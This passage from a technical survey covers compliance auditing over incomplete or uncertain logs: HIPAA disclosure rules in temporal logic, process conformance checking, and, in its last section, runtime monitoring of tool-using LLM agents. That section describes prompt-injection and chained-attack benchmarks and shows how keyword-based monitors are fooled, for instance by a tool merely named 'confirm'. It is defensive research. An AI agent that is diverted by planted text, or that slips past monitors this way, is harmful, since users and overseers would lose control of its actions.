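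Software that blocks forbidden disclosures cannot enforce such a law alone. Datta, Blocki and colleagues point out in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* that it may be impossible to tell at the time of a disclosure whether its purpose is legitimate or whether the hospital will later do what the law requires. They conclude that enforcement also needs audits afterward.

### One disclosure rule

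LTL treats "an approval occurs" as a single statement that is true or false at each step. *First-order temporal logic* adds variables for people, messages and other things, along with the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, use a rule based on HIPAA as an example. A hospital or doctor may send a patient's health information to somebody only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. With simplified names, the formula is:

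∀ s, r, m, u, q, t: send(s, r, m) ∧ purpose(m, u) ∧ about(m, q, t) ∧ health(t) → (doctor(r, q) ∧ treatment(u)) ∨ earlier consent(q, s, r, t)

Here s sends message m to r with purpose label u, and m contains information of kind t about patient q. The rule resembles the approval policy, with consent in place of approval, but each consent covers only one patient, sender, recipient and kind of information. LTL would need a separate formula for each combination, and there are infinitely many possible messages.

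The logic can also refer to clock times. A second rule requires the records department to answer a patient's request for her own information as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. The formula stores the time of the request in a variable and compares it with the time of the response.

### What the log leaves open

Garg and colleagues represent the log as a *partial structure*, which marks each basic statement with the names filled in, such as "B is C's doctor at time 7", as true, false or unknown. They distinguish four reasons a value can be unknown.

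| Kind of incompleteness | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective | A judgement that a program cannot make | Whether a procedure counts as treatment |
| Future | Events that have not happened yet | A response that is due in 20 days |
| Spatial | Facts stored somewhere else | A list of each patient's doctors on another machine |
| Past | Whether the system was active at some moment | A time that does not appear in the log |

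A later log can turn an unknown value into true or false, but it cannot change a value that is already definite, so a definite verdict on the whole policy is final. Similarly, closing a gap never reverses a verdict in Basin and colleagues' method.

### Reducing the policy to what remains

The algorithm, called *reduce*, takes a log and a policy and returns a *residual formula*, which contains what still has to be checked:

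1. It replaces each basic statement with true or false if the log settles it, and otherwise leaves the statement in place.
2. For "and" and "or", it reduces both parts.
3. For a rule of the form "for every x that meets condition c, φ holds", it finds every such x in the log, reduces φ for each, and joins the results with "and". It then adds a copy of the rule that excludes the cases already covered, because a later log may contain new ones.
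4. For "there exists an x", it does the same with "or".

The reduce algorithm extends the formula progression described earlier, which rewrites a requirement after each new event. With reduce, the new information can be about any time, including the distant past.

Step 3 finishes only if finitely many cases meet the condition. Garg and colleagues therefore exclude subjective statements from conditions and check in advance that the program can look up the values in some order. In the disclosure rule, the program reads the messages from the log, then finds the patients and kinds of information from each message's tags. If the condition required the tags of an unspecified message, the program would have to try every possible message.

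There are proofs that reduce always terminates and that any later log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual formula. The residual formula contains no individual statement that the log already settles.

### Two rounds of audit

Garg and colleagues work through an example with the second rule. The first log contains activity at times 1, 3 and 7, measured in days. Its only other content is that Alice requested her medical record at time 3. The residual formula has two parts:

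- The records department sends Alice her medical record by time 33, and responding earlier was infeasible.
- The rule holds for every other request.

At time 11, Bob in the records department sends Alice a message M. The second round of audit leaves the other requests as before and replaces Alice's part with a choice between two conditions:

- M contains her medical record, and responding was infeasible at time 3, at time 7 and at any other time between 3 and 11 that a later log may reveal.
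- Some other response by time 33 meets the rule.

The auditor must now determine whether M contains the record, whether a response was feasible at time 3, and whether one was feasible at time 7. A program cannot determine the first because the message may be free text.

If M contains the record and a response was infeasible at both times, Alice's request is settled as long as the log is complete between times 3 and 11. If the department could have responded at time 7, no later response can comply, so the violation is certain if the log is complete up to time 11. The residual formula still lists "some other response by time 33" as open, because reduce only looks for responses in the log and does not derive that every possible response would fail. Reduce is therefore sound but not complete. The open condition becomes false once time 33 has passed and the hospital knows that its log is complete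 up to then.

### How much of the law a program can check

The same group had earlier written all 84 of HIPAA's disclosure clauses as formulas. Of these, 81 fit the restricted logic that reduce needs. The other three fit if a person answers one part of each clause as a single question.

The 84 clauses contain 881 basic statements, of which 578, or about two thirds, are subjective. Garg and colleagues estimate that a program could check 402 of these with modest changes, such as standard message formats. That would leave 176, or 20 percent of the total, for people to check. The table gives their estimate of how much of each clause a program could then check.

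| Share of the clause's statements checked by program | Number of clauses |
| --- | --- |
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| 50 to 80% | 29 |
| Some, but less than 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

These figures describe the text of the law and don't measure an auditor's workload, because a clause that needs a person could apply to thousands of disclosures a day or to almost none. Garg and colleagues say that a more accurate assessment would need real data on how often each clause applies.

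The structure of the law also affects which verdicts are possible. Datta and colleagues divide the clauses into permissions and requirements. For example, one permission allows disclosure for treatment, and one requirement is that the patient authorize most uses of psychotherapy notes. A disclosure complies if it meets at least one applicable permission and every applicable requirement. An auditor can therefore prove a violation by finding one broken requirement, but to prove that a disclosure had no permission, the auditor must rule out every permission that might apply. Some permissions depend on beliefs, such as a hospital's suspicion that a death resulted from a crime.

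Datta and colleagues describe a second algorithm for the questions that people must still answer. It learns from past audits how often and how thoroughly to check them, taking into account the audit budget and the losses that violations cause.

### Faster audits and what they assume

*Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) presents an implementation of reduce that uses the policy's structure to choose database indexes. The implementation checks simulated logs against HIPAA, and the paper reports that it is fast enough for practical use.

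Reduce searches the stored log by brute force. In *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues present précis, a monitor that also keeps running tables of past events the policy may need, such as consents. When a disclosure occurs, précis looks up the consent in a table. It searches the log only for parts of the policy that would need an infinite table. On synthetic logs, it was up to 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast as a method similar to reduce for policies derived from HIPAA, and up to 1.5 times as fast for a financial privacy law.

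Précis, the faster monitor, makes stronger assumptions. It treats every basic statement as true or false at each point in the log, so it has no value for "unknown". It also requires a fixed deadline for every future duty, and HIPAA does not always set one. For example, if a patient arrives in a coma, the hospital may list her in its directory, but it must offer her a chance to opt out "when it becomes practicable". To monitor this duty with précis, someone would have to choose a deadline.

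Other tools address the size of the logs or the work of writing policies. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* (Basin, Krstić and colleagues) reviews more than a decade of work on MonPoly, which checks first-order temporal policies as events occur or on stored logs. *Checking System Compliance by Slicing and Monitoring Logs* (Harvan, Basin and colleagues, 2013) divides logs into slices so that compliance checks can scale. For the disclosure rule, an engineer could divide the log by patient, as long as each slice contains all of its patients' consents.

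Bichhawat, Fredrikson and Yang (2021), in *Automating Audit with Policy Inference*, infer the policy from the log and have a person validate it. Their algorithm finds the most restrictive policy, among those it can infer, that the log satisfies. The inferred policy will therefore allow any improper disclosure in the log unless the person notices it, and may be too strict if legitimate disclosures are missing. They tested a prototype on simulated hospital logs.

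### When the log contains no consent

In another of Garg and colleagues' examples, A sends B a message about C's medications at time 7. B is not C's doctor, and the log contains no consent from C. The hospital audits the log at time 10. If the log is complete up to then, reduce finds a violation. If it may be incomplete, the residual formula still includes the possibility that C consented at a time missing from the log. Garg and colleagues point out that replacing this part with "false" would be unsound.

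The conclusion "C did not consent" therefore depends on both the log and the assumption that the log contains every consent. Logicians call this a *closed-world assumption*. Garg and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, reduce finds every violation at the first audit after it occurs if the policy concerns only the past and contains no subjective statements.

A hospital can assume that some of its tables are complete without assuming it for all of them. In *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015), which applies such audits to encrypted logs, each table has an extra bit that marks it as closed or as open to new entries. A missing entry means "false" in a closed table and "unknown" in an open one. If only the table of consents is closed, the auditor can prove violations but cannot rule out unrecorded ones. If only the table of disclosures is closed, the auditor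 can clear each disclosure that has a recorded consent, but a missing consent does not prove a violation.

An auditor has good reason to doubt that a real log is complete. Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka (2016) note in *Correct Audit Logging* that developers may fail to record events and that major health systems do not log enough to determine whether they comply with HIPAA. Stanford's policy requires the hospital to keep log files only until someone has reviewed them and documented the review. If the hospital then deletes them, an auditor cannot conclude anything from the absence of an older entry.

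Even a small share of missing consents can make most apparent violations false alarms. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 disclosures that need consent, patients consented to 950 of them, and staff logged 90 percent of those consents. The log then contains 145 disclosures without a consent, but patients did consent to 95 of these, or about two thirds. If staff logged 99 percent of the consents, about 16 percent of the apparent violations would be false alarms.

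### Logs that disagree

Sometimes two logs contradict each other, as when one register shows that C consented and another shows that C refused. *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2013) covers both such contradictions and missing entries. If nobody knows which log is right, the simplest approach is to treat the disputed fact as unknown, because the possible traces include runs where it is true and runs where it is false.

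For the disclosure rule, an ordinary monitor can find the verdict by checking the logs twice, just as two runs with different time limits handled clock errors. The strict check counts disclosures in either log but only consents in both. The lenient check counts consents in either log but only disclosures in both. In the table, no recipient is the patient's doctor, and "neither" means that both logs rule the consent out.

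| Logs with the disclosure | Logs with the consent | Strict check | Lenient check | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Both | complies | complies | true |
| Both | One | violation | complies | inconclusive |
| Both | Neither | violation | violation | false |
| One | Both | complies | complies | true |
| One | Neither | violation | complies | inconclusive |

The two checks are enough because, under this rule, an extra disclosure can only cause a violation and an extra consent can only prevent one. So the strict check covers the worst possible run, and the lenient check covers the best. The roles are reversed for the rule about answering Alice's request, because an extra message from the records department can only help satisfy that rule.

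This method assumes that any combination of the disputed facts could be true. Suppose the first log contains a disclosure and an earlier consent to it, and the second contains neither. The strict check counts the disclosure but not the consent and finds a violation, so the verdict is inconclusive. But if one of the two logs is entirely right, the hospital complied either way. When that assumption holds, it is better to check each log separately and return a verdict only if both results agree.

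### Fields hidden from the auditor

The audit log contains health information, so a hospital may hide parts of it from an outside auditor. The way the hospital hides them affects how much the auditor can still check.

Suppose again that no recipient is the patient's doctor and that the log is otherwise complete. If the hospital replaces each patient's name with a unique code, used throughout the log, the auditor can still check the disclosure rule fully, because the check depends only on whether a consent and a disclosure concern the same patient.

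If the hospital removes patients' names from the log, the auditor often cannot match consents to disclosures. A disclosure is still definitely a violation if the log contains no earlier consent for that sender, recipient and kind of information. If the log does contain one, it may belong to another patient, so the verdict is inconclusive.

The auditor may still reach a verdict on the whole log. Suppose a clinic sent an insurer the same kind of information about 20 different patients, and the log contains only 19 consents, each covering one patient. At least one disclosure was a violation, although the auditor cannot tell which. Part-by-part three-valued evaluation would miss this, because it marks each of the 20 disclosures as unknown, and joining them with "and" gives unknown again. To detect that there was a violation, a monitor has to take into account that one consent cannot cover two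 patients.

The hospital can also replace the hidden fields with the answer to a question about them, such as whether the recipient was the patient's doctor. The auditor can then check that part of the rule without learning either person's name, but has to trust that the hospital's answer is correct.

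## Checking business-process logs with uncertain entries

The privacy rules in the previous section apply to single disclosures, but banks, hospitals and other organizations also want to know whether a whole case, such as a loan application or a hospital stay, followed the prescribed steps. *Conformance checking* checks this by comparing an *event log* with a *process model*. Each log entry contains a case number, an activity and a time, and the entries of one case, sorted by time, form its trace. The comparison can reveal inefficiencies and regulatory breaches, and leading vendors of process-analysis software have built it into their products, according to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026).

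### Constraints instead of a fixed flow

Many process models are flow charts that show every permitted sequence of activities, so any other sequence is a deviation. *Declare*, a language for process models, is more "open", as *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) puts it. Staff may do the tasks in any order that satisfies a list of constraints, such as:

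- *Precedence*: a deletion may occur only after an approval. This is the approval policy.
- *Response*: every request has a later answer.
- *Exclusion*: no case contains both an approval and a rejection.

Each constraint stands for a formula in LTL over finite traces, which has the same operators as ordinary LTL. The trace ends when the case does, so every constraint is either true or false for a finished case. This includes the response constraint, on which an ordinary LTL monitor never reaches a definite verdict. For cases that are still open, *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) uses four verdicts, including "presumably true" and "presumably false".

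### Counting the cheapest repairs

An organization usually wants to know how far a case deviated, as well as whether it did. An *alignment* pairs the trace with a complete run of the model, using three kinds of move:

- A *synchronous move* matches a log entry with the same activity in the model, and costs nothing.
- A *log move* removes an entry that the model does not allow at that point, and usually costs 1.
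- A *model move* inserts an activity that the model requires but the log lacks, and usually costs 1.

An optimal alignment has the lowest total cost. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes a method for Declare models that converts the constraints into an automaton and changes each trace into the most similar one that the automaton accepts. The trace "delete, approve" has a cost of 1 under the approval policy, because removing the deletion or inserting an approval at the start repairs it.

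Under this policy, a trace's cost is at most 1, since one inserted approval covers all later deletions. A case with 500 unapproved deletions therefore has the same cost as a case with one. If the analyst assigns a very high cost to inserted approvals, the trace's cost becomes the number of deletions before the first approval, which is a better measure of the harm.

Analysts often turn the cost into a *fitness* score, which *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) defines as 1 minus the cost divided by the worst possible cost. A case can score high despite a serious violation. For example, one unapproved deletion in a case with 1,000 entries gives a fitness of 0.999 if the worst alignment removes every entry.

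### Entries with several possible values

Some hospital staff enter their work at the end of a shift, and some systems store a date but no time. Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst (2020), in *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data*, propose recording this uncertainty in the log. They call it *strong uncertainty* when only the possible values are known and *weak uncertainty* when the probabilities are known too.

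| What is uncertain | Strong uncertainty | Weak uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | approve or review | approve 0.8, review 0.2 |
| Time | between day 1 and day 3 | each of the three days with probability 1/3 |
| Existence | may not have happened | happened with probability 0.9 |
| Case | case 12 or case 15 | case 12 with probability 0.6, case 15 with 0.4 |

Their example is a patient who joins a trial of a cancer drug. She had night sweats on day 5, which may not have been a symptom. A test on day 8 found a low platelet count, caused either by the cancer or by another drug. Her spleen became enlarged at some point between days 4 and 10, and she entered the trial on day 12. These four entries allow ten traces.

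For the approval policy, take an entry that is either "approve" or "review", dated between day 1 and day 3, and a deletion dated day 2. There are four possible traces:

| Possible trace | Complies | Cheapest repair | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| approve, delete | yes | none | 0 |
| delete, approve | no | insert an approval first, or remove the deletion | 1 |
| review, delete | no | the same | 1 |
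| delete, review | no | the same | 1 |

The cost is therefore 0 at best and 1 at worst. These bounds determine the verdict over all possible traces and also measure distance from compliance. The verdict is true if the upper bound is 0, false if the lower bound is above 0, and inconclusive otherwise, as it is here. If the entry is an approval with probability 0.8 and independently precedes the deletion with probability 0.5, the case complied with probability 0.4.

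### Computing the bounds

Pegoraro and colleagues find the lower bound without listing every possible trace:

1. They draw a graph with one node per entry, and an arrow from one entry to another if the first certainly came earlier.
2. They turn the graph into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as activities occur. Each possible label becomes an alternative branch, and an entry that may not have happened gets an extra branch that does nothing.
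3. They combine this net with the process model and search for the cheapest path through both.

The runs of the net are exactly the possible traces, so the search chooses a trace and its repairs together. In the approval example, the graph has no arrow between the two events because their dates overlap, and the search finds "approve, delete", which needs no repairs.

The upper bound is harder to compute because it requires the trace whose minimum repair is largest, and a search for the minimum repair does not find that trace. Pegoraro and colleagues compute the bound by aligning every possible trace, and leave a faster method to future work.

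The approval policy is simpler to check if the uncertainties in different entries are unrelated. The upper bound is 0 if, for each entry that could be a deletion, some other entry is certainly an approval, certainly happened and certainly came before it. Otherwise, the upper bound is 1.

Pegoraro and colleagues tested the method on simulated logs of 100 traces. For a model with 20 activities and uncertainty in 5 percent of the entries, listing every trace took about 1,000 times as long as using the net. In another test they duplicated 30 percent of the entries to create deviations. When they marked 16 percent of the entries as possibly not having happened, the lower bound fell by 31 percent, because the search could skip some of the duplicates. Adding a second possible label to entries hardly changed the lower bound, since a random label was seldom the right one.

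They also examined records from an Italian intensive care unit. One patient's triage had a date but no time. The cost of this case is 0 if triage took place on arrival, and 2 if it took place after the patient left, for one removal and one insertion. Another patient's record had four entries with no time, three of them for steps of a radiology exam. Staff knew that these steps come after triage and before dismissal, which left an interval of 77 minutes. The cost was between 0 and 6.

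Even without uncertain labels, larger logs take a long time to align when the order of the entries is only partly known. *Computing Alignments for Partially-ordered Traces Through Petri Net Unfoldings* (2025) uses a log of 13,087 loan applications with 262,200 events. The running time grew roughly exponentially with the alignment's total penalty for deviations, so the cases that deviate most, which an auditor most wants to examine, take the longest.

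### A solver for uncertain data

Some rules also depend on data, such as a rule that loans above 10,000 euros need a second approval. If a scanned form shows only that the amount is between 9,000 and 12,000, there are infinitely many possible traces, so no program can list them all. In *Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT (Extended Version)*, Felli, Gianola and colleagues (2022) use an SMT solver, the kind of program that earlier found possible event times for disagreeing clocks. The solver's unknowns include the steps of the model's run, each entry's label, time, position and data values, and whether to discard an entry that may not have happened. It finds the alignment with the lowest total penalty.

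Their entries have *confidence* values, which describe how far the analyst trusts the record and are not meant as probabilities. If c is the confidence that an entry happened and p is the confidence in the chosen label, keeping the entry adds a penalty of

θ = (1 − c) + (1 − p)

when the entry matches the model. When it does not, the repair cost is multiplied by 1 + θ. Discarding a doubtful entry costs c, and the solver cannot discard a certain one.

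In the approval example, suppose the entry certainly happened and the confidence in "approve" is 0.2. Choosing "approve" gives an alignment cost of 0.8, while choosing "review" gives 1.2 (0.2 plus 1 for the repair). The solver therefore chooses "approve", as it would at any confidence above zero. This makes the chosen alignment poor evidence that an approval took place, so the alignment cost is needed to show the doubt.

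This cost is not always the expected cost over the possible traces, although Felli and colleagues suggest reading it that way. For example, if an approval is certain and a later entry is either "view" or "review" with confidence 0.5 each, that entry adds 0.5 to the cost, although both readings comply.

With the penalties set to zero, the solver returns the same lower bound as Pegoraro and colleagues' method. It has no option for the upper bound. Felli and colleagues prove that the result is optimal and that the problem is NP-complete, as is the version without uncertainty. Their tool, cocomot, is a proof of concept, and they report no run times.

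### When the labels have probabilities

A neural network that labels video clips gives each label a probability. *Conformance Checking Over Stochastically Known Logs* (Bogdanov, Cohen and Gal, 2022) penalizes a match with a label of probability p by 1 − e^(1 − 1/p), which is 0 for p = 1, 0.22 for p = 0.8 and 0.98 for p = 0.2. As before, the alignment is the path with the lowest total penalty.

They tested this on the loan log and on a paint company's log of more than 1.5 million purchase-order events. From each they took 100 traces, learned a model from 15 and added random alternative labels to the other 85. As they made more entries uncertain, their cost rose. The lower bound fell, because a larger set of possible traces is more likely to include one that conforms. An organization judged by the lower bound alone would therefore look more compliant the more vaguely it kept its log. Cohen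 and Gal had already objected in *Uncertain Process Data with Probabilistic Knowledge* (2021) that replacing known probabilities with bounds discards information.

Another approach is to reconstruct the most plausible trace and check that. Choosing the most likely label for each entry separately can produce the wrong trace. In an example from *DDTR* (Matyash, Gal and Senderovich, 2025), the true trace began A, B, E, but the most likely labels were E, B, A, and the first of these had a probability of 0.34 against 0.33 for the next most likely label. Matyash et al. train a diffusion model, a type of neural network also used to generate images, on pairs of true and uncertain traces. It starts from a random trace and refines it step by step, guided by the label probabilities and, if available, a process model. On real logs, they report a relative improvement in accuracy of 5 to 25 percent over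 earlier methods, and the process model helped most when the labels were very noisy.

Using a process model to reconstruct uncertain log entries can hide violations from compliance checks. Suppose an entry is "review" with probability 0.6 and "approve" with probability 0.4, and a deletion follows. If the model requires approval before deletion, reconstruction favours "approve", which removes the possible violation before the check. *All Eyes on the Workflow* (2026), which extracts event logs from video using a few labelled examples of each activity, also notes that a clip may support several labels. An auditor would need all of them, with their probabilities.

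### Constraints with a probability or a degree

*Probabilistic Declare* assigns probabilities to constraints instead of log entries. For example, a bank might require that approval precede deletion in at least 90 percent of cases. *Temporal Logics Over Finite Traces with Uncertainty (Full Version)* (Maggi, Montali and Peñaloza, 2019) provides the underlying logic, in which every course a case could take remains possible until someone observes the case.

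Such constraints can conflict even if each is reasonable. *Enjoy the Silence* (2023) addresses this problem. Suppose at least half of all cases contain a deletion and at least 70 percent contain no approval. Then at least 20 percent contain a deletion without an approval, so precedence can hold in at most 80 percent of cases.

These constraints work well with uncertain entries because the overall result can be conclusive even when some cases are not. If 930 of 1,000 cases certainly comply, 30 certainly do not and 40 are undecided, the share that complied is between 93 and 97 percent. The bank has therefore met a 90 percent requirement, but it may or may not have met a 95 percent requirement.

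*Fuzzy* logic addresses a different problem, statements that are partly true. A half-completed approval form might count as an approval to degree 0.5 even though nobody doubts what is on it. *Time to Reason* (2026) defines three fuzzy versions of finite-trace LTL, which differ in how they combine degrees. Suppose three entries before a deletion each count as an approval to degree 0.4. In the standard forms of the three logics, the degree to which at least one approval came first is:

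| Logic | Rule for "x or y" | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel | the larger of x and y | 0.4 |
| Product | x + y − xy | 0.784 |
| Łukasiewicz | x + y, but at most 1 | 1 |

If the degrees were probabilities, each logic would match one of the assumptions about related errors from the camera example: the labels are right or wrong together, they are independent, or their errors overlap as little as possible.

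### Recording error or real deviation

The alignment of a lone "delete" contains an inserted approval, but it does not show whether the software failed to log the approval or nobody gave it. The interpretation depends on how far the analyst trusts the log and the model, which *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (2025) makes explicit. The analyst must treat every difference as a real deviation if they trust the log completely, or as a recording error if they trust the model completely.

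How often a behaviour occurs cannot show whether an apparent violation is real or a logging error. Pegoraro and colleagues describe methods that treat rare behaviour as noise and filter it out or repair it, but an unapproved deletion may be rare because most staff follow the rule. *Stochastic Alignments* (2025) weighs the cost of an alignment against the likelihood of the model's path. This may help an analyst guess what a clerk forgot to log, but it cannot show that the clerk followed the rule on that occasion.

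Explicit uncertainty works better because it uses knowledge of how the log was recorded. When the lower bound is above 0, the declared recording errors cannot explain the deviation. When only the upper bound is above 0, the auditor knows which entries to check against a paper form or another department's system.

The result still depends on declaring the right errors. The taxonomy covers entries for events that may not have happened, but not events that are missing from the log. If approvals sometimes go missing, an analyst can add an uncertain approval entry by hand, with a timestamp that could be any time up to the deletion. The cost of a lone "delete" is then between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 1.

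Background knowledge can also hide a violation. In the intensive care example, the analysts narrowed the missing times by assuming that radiology comes after triage. If the model requires the same order, the check can no longer find a patient whose radiology exam came before triage.

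## Judging AI agents from recorded tool calls

Conformance checking compares a case with steps laid down in advance, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it works. The agent's core is a language model, a neural network that generates text. A surrounding program connects the model to *tools*, which are functions such as "read the inbox", "send money" or "delete a file". When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

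The record of a run contains the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls with their arguments, and the tool results. Deletions are easy to find because each one is a call to a tool whose name indicates what it does. Approvals are harder to find. An approval may be a call to a tool that asks the user for confirmation, a message such as "yes, go ahead", or a button click that is never logged. The model may also write that the user has approved something, but Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that such a statement is not evidence of approval.

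A recorded tool call proves only that the agent attempted an action. Suppose the file store refuses a deletion, the user then approves it, and the agent tries again successfully. If the policy requires approval before deletion, the first attempt violates it but the completed deletion does not. Ferrando keeps the refused attempt in the audit history. A monitor that decides whether the next call may go ahead should not treat that attempt as a permanent violation, because it would then block every later call.

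### Replaying old runs through MonPoly

Benchmarks for agents often include recordings of the runs that their makers tested. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a different paper from the one on silent false all-clears, checked such recordings against five general rules without running any agent. They wrote the rules in first-order temporal logic, the kind of language that auditors used for medical disclosures, and gave them to the monitor MonPoly. Each rule requires an approval before one kind of risky action:

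- deleting or cancelling something;
- switching off a protection;
- paying or transferring money;
- sending or sharing data;
- changing a device or its configuration.

For a run c, the first rule is:

G(destructive(c) → once approval(c))

Here "once" means now or at some earlier point. This is the approval policy, except that one approval of anything covers every later risky action in the run.

Before the check, a program turns each run into events by looking for words such as "delete" or "confirm" in the tool names. In one run from the benchmark STAC, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named "confirm for deletion" and deletes something. The program drops the first two calls and keeps "approval, destructive", so the checker finds no violation. It has missed an attack, since every run in STAC is a chain of calls that each look harmless until the last one does damage.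 The agent called a tool with "confirm" in its name, but this does not establish that a person confirmed anything.

The other main benchmark, AgentDojo, tests whether text planted in emails or documents can divert an agent from its user's task. Its main recordings come from the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o running without any defence, and much newer models have since replaced that version. A third benchmark, R-Judge, contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

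| Recordings | Number | Flagged by at least one rule | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAC attack chains | 483 | 347 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 123 | 36 | 29.3% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 301 | 71 | 23.6% |
| Safe R-Judge records | 270 | 44 | 16.3% |

The STAC figure counts only alarms on the final, harmful call. In AgentDojo's recordings of 22 undefended models, 48.4 to 91.7 percent of successful attacks were flagged, depending on the model, as were 16.7 to 34.8 percent of harmless runs.

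At GPT-4o's rates, most alarms would be false when attacks are rare. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, 10,000 runs would produce about 70 correct alarms and about 2,900 false ones. Kekatos and colleagues therefore describe the general rules as suitable for picking out runs for human review but not for blocking calls.

Their method description mentions an export to MonPoly only for STAC and some smaller examples, so the other counts appear to come from their own implementation of the same rules. On STAC, their implementation, MonPoly, MonPoly's formally verified version and the independent monitor DejaVu all flagged the same 347 chains. This is good evidence that the monitors evaluate the rule correctly, but it does not test the translation into events, which all four shared.

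The translation initially contained errors. The program searched tool names for "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, and found it in the names of tools for inviting people to the chat service Slack. Each invitation therefore counted as an approval and stopped the rules from raising alerts for the rest of the run. The program also counted some tools that only look up past transactions as payments. Correcting these errors raised the share of successful AgentDojo attacks flagged from 61.6 to 70.1 percent and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7 to 29.3 percent.

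### Why the rules only spotted risky actions

No AgentDojo run contains an approval, so the condition "once approval" is false at every step and the rule reduces to "no risky action ever occurs". The temporal part of the formula therefore has no effect, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have flagged the same runs.

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where attackers and ordinary users both want the agent to move money, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless runs. In its travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, they flagged 16.5 percent of successful attacks and 11.1 percent of harmless runs.

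Kekatos and colleagues then counted how many recordings contain the information that rules about history depend on.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Clock times | none | none | none |
| State before and after a change | none | none | none |

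Because the times are missing, policies with deadlines can't be checked, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test such policies. Under one policy, consent to export data lasts 24 hours. The user consents at hours 0 and 50, and the agent exports at hours 12, 48 and 60. MonPoly flags only the export at hour 48. Without the times, the record is "consent, export, export, consent, export". Each export follows a consent, but any of them could have come more than 24 hours after the latest consent, so the verdict is inconclusive.

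The records used in real investigations have similar gaps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had no recorded times for individual actions and had to reconstruct approximate ones. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown share ended early.

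### Could anybody have approved?

A missing approval can mean that nobody approved, that nobody recorded the approval, or that the program did not recognise it. In AgentDojo's runs, nobody could have approved. Each of its 6,899 GPT-4o recordings contains exactly one user message, which sets the task at the start, so the user cannot reply to a proposed action, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools grants approval. In the 4.6 percent of runs counted as containing user confirmation, the program must therefore have counted something else, perhaps wording in the opening message.

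STAC gives the user several turns, 2.61 per run on average. When Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages as well as the tool names, the number of chains with an approval rose from 6 to 39 on a strict reading and to 70 on a loose one. Only 3 of the 483 chains, or 0.6 percent, had an approval before the harmful step.

As a control, they examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service for an airline and a shop. Its written policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and the user has 7.08 turns per run on average. In 1,039 runs (52.5 percent), the user explicitly gave permission before the change, so approvals do appear in agent recordings when the user has a chance to give them. Each of these messages answered a turn in which the agent had called no tool, which fits a reply to a proposal. τ-bench has no approval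 tool either, so a search of its tool names finds none of these approvals.

Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on τ-bench because its runs have no attack labels. They suggest that the most valuable new benchmark would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's labels.

### What a missing approval proves

Ferrando gives a formal condition for when a record is good enough. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives of a trace τ, and b(τ) the correct answer for that trace. The record is *sufficient* if, for all traces τ and τ′ that can occur in the deployment:

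obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

Ferrando proves that a monitor can always give the correct answer from its record exactly when, for every record, all the traces that could have produced it have the same answer. In the proof, the monitor gives each record the answer those traces share.

The condition covers only traces that can occur, so a record that is sufficient in one setting may not be in another. The table applies the condition to a record that contains a risky action but no recognised approval.

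| Setting | Could there have been an approval? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | No, because the user has no turn after the proposal | false |
| STAC or τ-bench, tool names only | Yes, in a user's message | inconclusive |
| STAC or τ-bench, whole conversation read by a person | No, if users can approve only in the conversation | false |
| Deployed agent with approvals by telephone or button | Yes, outside the record | inconclusive |

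In AgentDojo, then, "no approval" is true of the run itself, so the rules' verdict of false is correct even for the 36 harmless runs, which did break the rule as written. The rule is at fault, because a user who opens with "pay this bill" has already authorised a payment. An engineer could count the opening message as an approval, but the monitor would then have to decide whether it covers the payment the agent is about to make.

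A monitor that reads only tool names would do badly on the τ-bench recordings. About 1,756 of the runs (88.7 percent) contain a call that changes something, and a monitor that recognised all these calls would flag every one of those runs because it would find no approvals. In at least 1,039 of them, about 59 percent, the user had given permission. The other 700 or so may contain real violations, or permission given in words that the search did not cover, and only reading the messages can show which.

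The same doubt affects few of the verdicts on the STAC recordings. Kekatos and colleagues counted at most three chains with an approval in time, so reading the messages would change at most three of the 347 verdicts. But their count depends on keywords, which could miss a casual "sure, do it".

A company's own agent is closer to the last row. Its users may approve actions in another program, so an approval missing from the agent's log proves a violation only if we assume the log would contain every approval. Hospital records require the same assumption about consents.

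### What each extra field makes possible

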